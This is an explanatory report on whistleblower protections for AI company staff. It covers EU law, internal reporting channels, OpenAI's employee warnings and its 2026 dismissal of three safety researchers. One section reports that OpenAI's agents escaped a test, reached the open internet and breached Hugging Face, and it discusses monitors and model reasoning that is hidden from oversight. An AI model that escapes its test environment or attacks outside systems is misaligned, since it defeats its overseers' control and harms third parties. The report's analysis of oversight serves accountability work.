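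The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers many more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also covers people who learn of a breach at another organisation through their own work, which should include outside testers. The protection extends to "facilitators", who confidentially help someone make a report, and to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report.

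The person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the Directive's scope. Reasonable suspicions count, as do reports about attempts to conceal a breach. But the report must concern a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule. A danger that involves neither falls outside the Directive, although it would be enough under section 740.

If an employer dismisses someone who made a report, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. A person who meets the Directive's conditions is not liable for breaking a nondisclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive these rights, and member states must penalise companies that hinder reporting. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have legally barred a former employee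 from reporting such a breach.

### Deadlines, and when going public is protected

In the European Union, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it what they are doing about it within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities must also acknowledge a report within seven days, and they have three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An employee can report directly to an authority without telling the company.

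The Directive protects a public disclosure if the person first reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting to the company, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline. The table shows how long an employee might have to wait before going public if nobody acts, assuming the authority's feedback period starts when it acknowledges the report. The Directive does not specify when that period starts.

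| Route | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| Straight to an authority, ordinary case | 3 months and 7 days |
| Straight to an authority, justified extension | 6 months and 7 days |
| Company first, then an authority with an extension | 9 months and 14 days |

If the employee goes to the authority on the day of the company's deadline, the longest wait is therefore about nine and a half months. Someone who reported to the company on 4 January 2027 might have to wait until 18 October.

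These figures apply only if the company and the authority fail to act. If the authority opens a serious investigation within six months, it has probably taken appropriate action, and the employee cannot rely on a missed deadline. The Directive sets no time limit for finishing an investigation.

An employee can go public without waiting if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence. According to the information site artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states' laws differ on the right to go public and often make it a last resort, so it is worth seeing a lawyer in one's own country first.

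### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened its online *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* in November 2025. The tool accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models, in any official EU language and with supporting documents. Reporters don't have to give their names, and they can answer the AI Office's questions anonymously through a secure inbox.

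Pingen adds that the tool uses certified encryption and that the AI Office restricts which of its staff can see a report. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The encryption and access limits protect a reporter's identity only at the AI Office. The company may still be able to guess who sent a file if only four people have opened it. The Directive protects anonymous reporters who are later identified.

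The Commission appears to have published no figures on the tool's use, including how many reports it has received. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission each year any statistics they have on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

Customers have a separate tool for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says anyone can use it, but not anonymously. The shop owner might be able to use it, but would first have to suspect that the advice was biased.

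### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture", and Measure 8.3 gives examples of how to do so. One, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes, is to inform workers every year of the company's whistleblower protection policy and make the policy readily available, for instance on its website. Others include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models.

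The companies that signed this chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR. Meta declined to sign the Code. A signatory's promise is fairly weak because Measure 8.3 offers examples of good practice rather than duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. An employee could tell the AI Office that a signatory had ignored the measure, but probably could not sue over it.

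### Engineers in California

Most people who train these companies' models work in the United States under American contracts. The AI Act still applies to the models because it binds providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are established (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). But the Directive protects people whose working relationship falls under EU law (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and an engineer in San Francisco normally has no such relationship. Nor does a researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, since the United Kingdom has left the EU.

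An engineer in California can send a report through the AI Office's tool, but American law might not protect them. Section 1102.5 does not cover violations of EU law, and the federal trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, such as sending training records to the AI Office. The engineer would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General under the state's consumer protection law. A lawyer could then advise on whether the engineer can also tell the AI Office anything.

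The Code of Practice may be the only European instrument that directly helps an engineer working outside Europe, because Measure 8.3 refers to workers without limiting the term to those in Europe. A signatory that told only its Dublin staff about its whistleblower policy would be following the Code only in part.

### The test case in an EU office

If one of the 34 employees works in the company's Dublin office on an Irish contract, and the company sells its model in the EU, a private customer who received the same biased comparison would be a better example to lead with than the shop owner. The EU's main law on unfair commercial practices protects consumers, and the shop owner is buying for a business.

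The AI Act may offer a stronger argument. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including what the model is designed to optimise for, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The Code also calls on signatories to tell the AI Office which principles they intend their most advanced models to follow and how the models should prioritise them. If the company left the slant out of these documents, it would have misinformed its regulator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no comparable account of a model's values.

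The Dublin employee may never have seen the documentation, but a reasonable suspicion that it is false would be enough for a report. The report could also mention the legislator's aide, because manipulation of important decision-makers is one of the systemic risks that signatories to the Code must assess.

The employee would do best to report directly to the AI Office. Reporting internally first would add more than three months to the wait, and the report might reach the chief executive. Under its own timetable, the AI Office should confirm within about three weeks whether it can handle the case. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to the model.

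If the AI Office did nothing for three months, or six with an extension, the employee could tell a newspaper about the biased advice and still be protected by the Directive. To be safe, the employee should also report to the competent Irish authority at the start, since the Directive's deadlines are written for national authorities. The employee should publish only what is needed to reveal the breach. A few training examples and a comparison of the model's answers would probably be enough, and posting the entire training set could forfeit the protection.

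## Internal reporting channels and the warnings before the Hugging Face breach

AI companies offer their employees several ways to report a concern internally, from talking to a manager to using the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. Two OpenAI employees instead emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and breached Hugging Face.

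### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy is the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Karl Koch's nonprofit. The first version, from October 2024, was three pages long and followed the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The current version (OpenAI, 2026) is 13 pages long and applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company.

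The policy distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company rules, for example through fraud, harassment or bypassing access controls. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model could harm someone. The policy's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in pre-launch testing, and a model that produces "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs".

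OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge each report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the investigation, and normally sends an update within 30 days. The investigator gathers documents, interviews people and then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.

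A safety concern gets a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and suitable experts consider whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. If so, the team can treat the matter as a business decision and close it. It can also pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy sets no deadline for the review.

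Anyone covered by the policy can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened in April 2024. They can also go to a government agency or Congress without telling the company. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct that colleagues should report. Only an appendix for the European Union mentions that the law sometimes protects public disclosure.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and judged that the new version at least partly addresses eight of them. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. The policy still offers no appeal and no separate route for accusations against senior leaders. It also omits the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI may provide them anyway. It does seem to let all staff use the anonymous line for SB 53 reports, while the law requires this only for covered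 employees.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, but AIWI warns that an internal policy usually gives American employees no enforceable rights beyond those the law provides. OpenAI's definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a company would probably describe a dismissal it wanted to defend.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The published part covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic said that other, unpublished policies covered other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees and board members can use the reporting channel, and outside research partners apparently can too.

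Reports can be anonymous and go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about that officer go instead to the company's president, who was Daniela Amodei, the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic is the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its channel works. AIWI welcomed this, but did not yet know what Anthropic would measure or whether it would publish the results.

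The other three companies had not published a whistleblowing policy for their AI staff when AIWI checked in January 2026. Google DeepMind relies partly on Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google privately gave the institute more detail about investigations and confidentiality. xAI told the institute in July 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI's employees, according to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Meta and Google's parent company did not answer questions for Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

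Few policies mention the kind of wrongdoing in the test case. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies partly on whether they protect staff who report that their employer deliberately deceived evaluators, regulators or the public. Six scored zero on that criterion. The scores predate OpenAI's revision and Anthropic's publication, so one or two companies might now do better.

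### The campaign for publication and the employee survey

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it at the start, including Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). One AI company, which Koch would not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

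The campaign's open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets and that outsiders cannot check a policy they cannot read. It asks companies to publish their policies first and then figures on how they work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many whistleblowers later left. No major AI company publishes such figures, though companies in other industries do. In a 2024 study of about 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

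The second request is more useful to an employee deciding whether to file a report, because that employee wants to know what happened to earlier reports, and a policy only describes what should happen.

There is little evidence on what employees think of internal reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors and found that a large share did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. One person wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

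A newer survey by AIWI may be more informative. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they can use. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the questions. AIWI appears not to have released results or a sample size yet.

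Employees choose whether to take part in the survey, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so comparing companies will be hard. To exclude impostors without identifying anyone, AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on completion.

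### How an anonymous channel works

An anonymous hotline is usually a website that an outside supplier runs. Anthropic uses one from the compliance software company NAVEX, and OpenAI's Integrity Line also has a web address separate from OpenAI's website. Typically, the reporter fills in a form without giving a name and receives a case number and password. The supplier forwards the message to the company but withholds technical details such as the reporter's IP address. Investigators post questions on the site, and the reporter logs back in to answer them.

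OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" that would reveal who sent an anonymous report. Even if that is right, the reporter can leave traces elsewhere. A work laptop may record a visit to the hotline, and an attached file may contain the name of the person who downloaded it. The company also logs who opened which training records. AIWI advises people taking its survey to use a personal device and a private network, and the same precaution makes sense when filing a report.

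The contents of a report can also identify its author. In the test case, only six people besides the chief executive know about the order to retrain the model, so an anonymous report that describes the order must come from one of them or from someone they told. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to tell six people apart, and an investigator could learn them by asking ordinary questions, such as whether the reporter was at the first meeting, prepared the data, or had worked on the previous model.

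The chief executive might not need to know which of the six made the report to retaliate. Moving all six to other projects would punish the reporter and warn the rest. The reporter could leave out identifying details, but a vague report is easier to dismiss. OpenAI's policy warns that the company might be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

The 34 employees who could find the change in the training records are harder to identify at first, because a report about slanted training examples could come from any of 40 people. But if the logs show that only three of them opened the relevant file that month, the reporter is easier to identify than one of the six would be. A company could reduce this problem by having many employees routinely review training records, so that opening a file wouldn't attract attention.

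### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The New York Times revealed the two employees' warnings on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard republished the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees had written that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure the models' abilities and secure them. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

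The newspaper saw the messages, so the warning and the executives' reply are well supported. Only the employees' accounts support the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The headline's "ignored" is also slightly misleading, because the executives weighed the warning against the release schedule, decided to keep the schedule, and gave a reason in their reply.

OpenAI had other evidence of the problem before the attack. An internal team saw in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI took a week to find out that the agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

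In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a first letter from members of Congress demanding more information about the attack (Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI's reply did not mention the employees' warnings. Casar and other House Democrats complained about that omission in October, after The New York Times had reported the warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers' account of the warnings cites the newspaper, so it is not independent confirmation.

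| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the July breach | Two employees email executives about monitoring |
| Late May | An internal team sees models in testing reach the open internet |
| June | An alert fails to stop the evaluation |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI finds out a week later |
| 10 August | Casar and colleagues ask OpenAI for information |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the attack |
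| 31 August | OpenAI replies to Casar without mentioning the warnings |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports the warnings |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats raise the warnings with OpenAI |

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that the company needed to improve its safety work faster and had slowed some research. In the remarks reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the newspaper's report, he did not dispute that executives received the emails.

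Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. When OpenAI later ran its new monitors on a replay of the events, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees had identified an important weakness. But OpenAI was testing the monitors on an attack it already understood, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one. Executives at a company of OpenAI's size also receive many warnings, and nobody outside knows how many other emails expressed as much concern about problems that never happened.

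The employees appear to have written directly to executives, and a formal report might not have been much more effective. The policy lists weak monitoring as an example of an AI safety concern, but Compliance would have considered whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives had the authority to decide, and the employees had emailed them about the risk, so Compliance could have followed the policy exactly, closed the matter as a business decision and left the tests running.

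The public learned of the warnings probably more than four months after the employees sent them, and only because insiders talked to reporters. Neither employee had permission to speak publicly. If they themselves gave reporters the messages, OpenAI's policy treats that as misconduct, and California law does not clearly protect it.

### Why companies and employees use internal channels

Colleagues can often judge a technical concern better than a regulator can. OpenAI argues in its policy that people need a lot of context to evaluate safety concerns, and it recommends raising most of them in ordinary discussions about research and launches. A colleague can open the training records the same afternoon, while a regulator may need months to obtain them. An internal report also reveals no trade secrets to outsiders, so the employee has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

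Some evidence suggests that internal reporting helps companies too. A 2020 study at George Washington University, which AIWI cites, covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. This association may not be causal, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

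Open pressure from staff can also work. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that researchers and other employees say they pushed OpenAI towards supporting state AI laws. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. But they were arguing about public positions, and staff cannot campaign against decisions they don't know about, such as a retraining.

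The main objection to internal channels is that reports usually end up with the people in charge. At OpenAI, the executives who heard the warning were also responsible for releasing the models on time. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers owe their duty to the company. OpenAI has moved the main role in internal reporting from its lawyers to Compliance, but AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the executives.

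Internal reporting may also carry a higher risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, but people who did so made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but if the groups were the same, people who first reported internally would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Some gap is likely because an employer cannot punish someone for a report it has not heard about.

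### What the White House accord asks for

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump, on 29 September 2026, the same day the warnings became public. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

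Employees could report concerns to a safety team with more expertise than a general compliance office. Whether the team would help against the company's own leaders depends on details the standards have yet to settle, such as whether it must accept anonymous reports, whether it can see training records, and whether it answers to the board or the chief executive. Before the attack, OpenAI had staff who understood the danger but lacked the power to stop a test.

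Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that a company faces no legal penalty for breaking them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) objects that a company under a voluntary system can share what it likes and hide the rest. Two days after signing the commitments, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders.

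### An anonymous report about the chief executive

Suppose the company in the test case has adopted OpenAI's policy word for word. One of the 34 employees finds the slanted training examples and reports them through the anonymous line. If the employee describes them as a cause of biased answers, Compliance will probably treat the report as an AI safety concern. It will find that the chief executive approved the change knowing what it would do, and it could then close the matter even though the company is still deceiving its customers.

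The employee would do better to allege that the company is misleading customers in breach of consumer protection law, because that would count as reporting misconduct. Compliance should acknowledge the report by Wednesday, check for conflicts of interest and send an update within 30 days. But the investigators work for the chief executive. They would probably need help understanding the training records, and the people who work on those records might include some of the six. The chief executive could hear about the report within days and have time to prepare an explanation.

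The investigators are then supposed to agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. A chief executive has no manager except the board, so a conscientious head of Compliance would take the case to the Audit Committee, which could hire outside lawyers and secure the records. The policy permits this but does not require it, so the board might learn of the change within a few weeks or not at all. Failing that, directors would learn of it from SB 53's quarterly reports only if the employee also alleged something that law covers.

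Anthropic's published policy would probably be less useful here. It is about catastrophic risk, and slanted shopping advice does not obviously breach it, so the report might belong under one of the company's unpublished policies. Even if the Responsible Scaling Officer accepted the report, the published exception for accusations against that officer would not cover one against the chief executive.

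An employee who suspects the chief executive of wrongdoing could reduce these risks by reporting to California's Attorney General first. OpenAI's policy allows this without notice to the company, and section 1102.5 protects a reasonable report of a legal violation. If the employee later reported internally, the company would be less likely to have a chance to destroy the evidence before the authorities heard of it.

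### An anonymous report about a lone engineer

The same channel should work much better if a single engineer slanted the model without permission. Bypassing access controls is misconduct under the policy, and the company's leaders would want to stop it. The security team could suspend the engineer's access, copy the logs and compare the deployed model with the last approved version. The company could restore that version within days, and the person who reported the change would have little to fear from management.

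The investigation could still go wrong at the start if the report mentions only strange training data. Compliance may then consult the specialist who knows that data best, who may be the engineer who slanted it. A colleague who files the report should therefore identify the files and ask the security team to preserve the logs before anyone contacts the training team.

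## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, say that they shared nothing confidential and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. American whistleblower law barely protects employees who discuss concerns about a model with outside safety organisations, even though these are an obvious place to take them.

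### What the three did at OpenAI

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, look at internal records of the attack.

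Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of misbehaviour. A design that hides some of the reasoning weakens this check, even if it makes the model more capable. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's top executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep the reasoning understandable.

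Wang was a program manager on the safety team. According to the three researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

### The phone checks and the Signal chats

On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported on Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a later Wall Street Journal report. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met.

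In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The security team found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear after a certain time, according to Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026).

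The three researchers' use of disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so would many people who value their privacy, and AI safety researchers tend to be careful about security. The setting would be more incriminating if few of their colleagues used it. It also deleted messages that might have cleared the three.

OpenAI may still have had good reason to object to the deletion of the chats. California had been investigating the Hugging Face attack since the summer, and a company under investigation generally has to preserve relevant records. If the chats concerned the attack, deleting them could have caused legal trouble for OpenAI. The company has not publicly given this as its reason.

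The phone checks themselves were probably lawful if they took place in California. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking to see an employee's personal messages, but it exempts messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An investigation of a suspected leak of model designs would probably qualify.

### When OpenAI dismissed them

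Most accounts date the dismissals to Thursday 1 October. Free Press Journal gives that date, Curi, writing the next morning, says Thursday, and a Fortune commentary by Koch, Turner and Scorah puts them two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. OpenAI's statement of 9 October, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), says only "last week", as do NPR and Forlini. Emarat Al Youm, writing on 23 October, puts the dismissals in the previous month, September. It may have confused them with the phone checks, although 30 September would also fit OpenAI's "last week".

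### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The first version of The Wall Street Journal's report did not name the researchers. The Journal later added the three names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October, a week after the first report, addressed to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

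In their letter, the three researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information or doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to honour its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, and wrote that OpenAI's handling of the matter was making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

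Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Wang was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it.

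OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo that OpenAI said it had sent to staff two days earlier, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

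On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer the letter, but a committee could issue a subpoena.

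The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers' own account differs slightly. They say they only had conversations that their jobs required, and they do not claim to have revealed wrongdoing to anyone outside the company.

### The case for each side

OpenAI's best argument is that it had a real security problem. The article about Astra suggested that someone had revealed details of an unreleased design, which a rival or a foreign government might want. An employee can be sincere about safety and still break the rules that protect such information. Wang acknowledges opening the email but disputes that this is why she was dismissed. Many other employees who criticise the company's direction have kept their jobs, and Curi describes researchers who openly clash with company strategy and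 sometimes change it.

OpenAI's later conduct also helps its case. In mid-November it named METR as one of four outside evaluators that would work inside the company, which would be odd if it had dismissed the researchers to get rid of METR.

The researchers' best argument is that OpenAI has accused them of mishandling information without publicly identifying any. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and Wang says she opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI gave the three researchers different reasons, and if it had caught one of them leaking a model design, it would presumably have told that person. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

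The Fortune commentary makes the broader case against OpenAI. Koch, Turner and Scorah, advocates who help AI whistleblowers, argue that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That would be a serious contradiction if the dismissals were about METR, but OpenAI has not said they were, and the later reports focused on Greenblatt. OpenAI could welcome METR's investigation and also forbid employees to discuss Astra's design with a researcher elsewhere without contradicting itself.

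The public record is too incomplete to settle the dispute. In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, the recipients or the rules it said the three had broken. It isn't publicly known who spoke to The Information, or whether the security team read any incriminating messages or found only the setting that deletes messages. OpenAI may also have had good grounds to dismiss some of the three researchers but not others.

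### Would the law have protected them?

Whistleblower law probably did not protect the researchers' conversations with outsiders, whichever side is right. If one of them told Greenblatt how Astra worked, neither section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code nor SB 53 would cover it, because neither lists outside researchers among the recipients of protected disclosures. If the three shared only what their jobs required, they were not reporting wrongdoing, which is what these laws protect.

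Section 1102.5 also covers disclosures that an employer only suspects, but the suspected recipient must be on the statute's list. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of talking to a researcher at a nonprofit, who would not be on that list. The three would have a better claim if the company had feared they were about to go to the Attorney General. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not have covered these conversations either, because its list also leaves out outside researchers.

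The three researchers would have a stronger claim based on what they told their managers. Korbak and Balesni were investigating a serious safety incident, so they were very likely covered employees under SB 53. If either of them warned a superior that Astra's design made a catastrophic loss of control substantially more likely, or that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, SB 53 would probably protect that warning as long as the belief behind it was reasonable. However, the public accounts describe the three as arguing for general policies, such as monitorable models and more access for evaluators. Those arguments are probably too general to count as reports of a specific danger or a legal violation.

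The time limit for suing under section 1102.5 is generally three years, so the researchers could sue as late as autumn 2029. If they made no protected report, a claim under that section would fail at the first step. OpenAI would then not have to meet the heavier burden of proof that California puts on employers, and it could lawfully have dismissed the researchers just because it no longer trusted them.

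### Two earlier dismissals, and why retaliation is hard to prove

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and technical secrets from espionage. According to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

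OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing information with outside researchers, the same reason it gave for the 2026 dismissals. But he had also given the board a specific written warning about poor security. California law at the time mainly protected reports of illegal acts, and poor security is often legal. Today he could argue that SB 53 protects such a memo, if he were a covered employee and the security weakness created a catastrophic risk.

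OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 over alleged discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to the North Dakota radio station KFGO, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI did not accuse her of leaking information.

In each case, OpenAI gave a reason that would justify a dismissal if true, but outsiders could not check it. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the executive's dismissal was retaliation. The timing of a dismissal is often a whistleblower's best evidence, but it is weaker evidence for safety staff. Raising concerns is part of their job, so almost any safety researcher who loses a job will have raised one recently.

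Comparing the three researchers with other employees would be more informative. Suppose OpenAI's security team had found 60 employees who used disappearing messages with outside researchers. A court would have good reason to suspect retaliation if OpenAI dismissed only the three who had campaigned for more outside scrutiny, but little reason if it dismissed all 60. Only OpenAI has the records needed for this comparison, and a former employee usually has to sue to see them.

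Courts often treat a changing explanation for a dismissal as a sign that the employer is hiding its real motive. An employee will struggle to show that the explanation changed if the employer never wrote down the first one.

### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, and both companies announced arrangements that autumn.

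In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI described its own arrangement in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test AI models or study how they work. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

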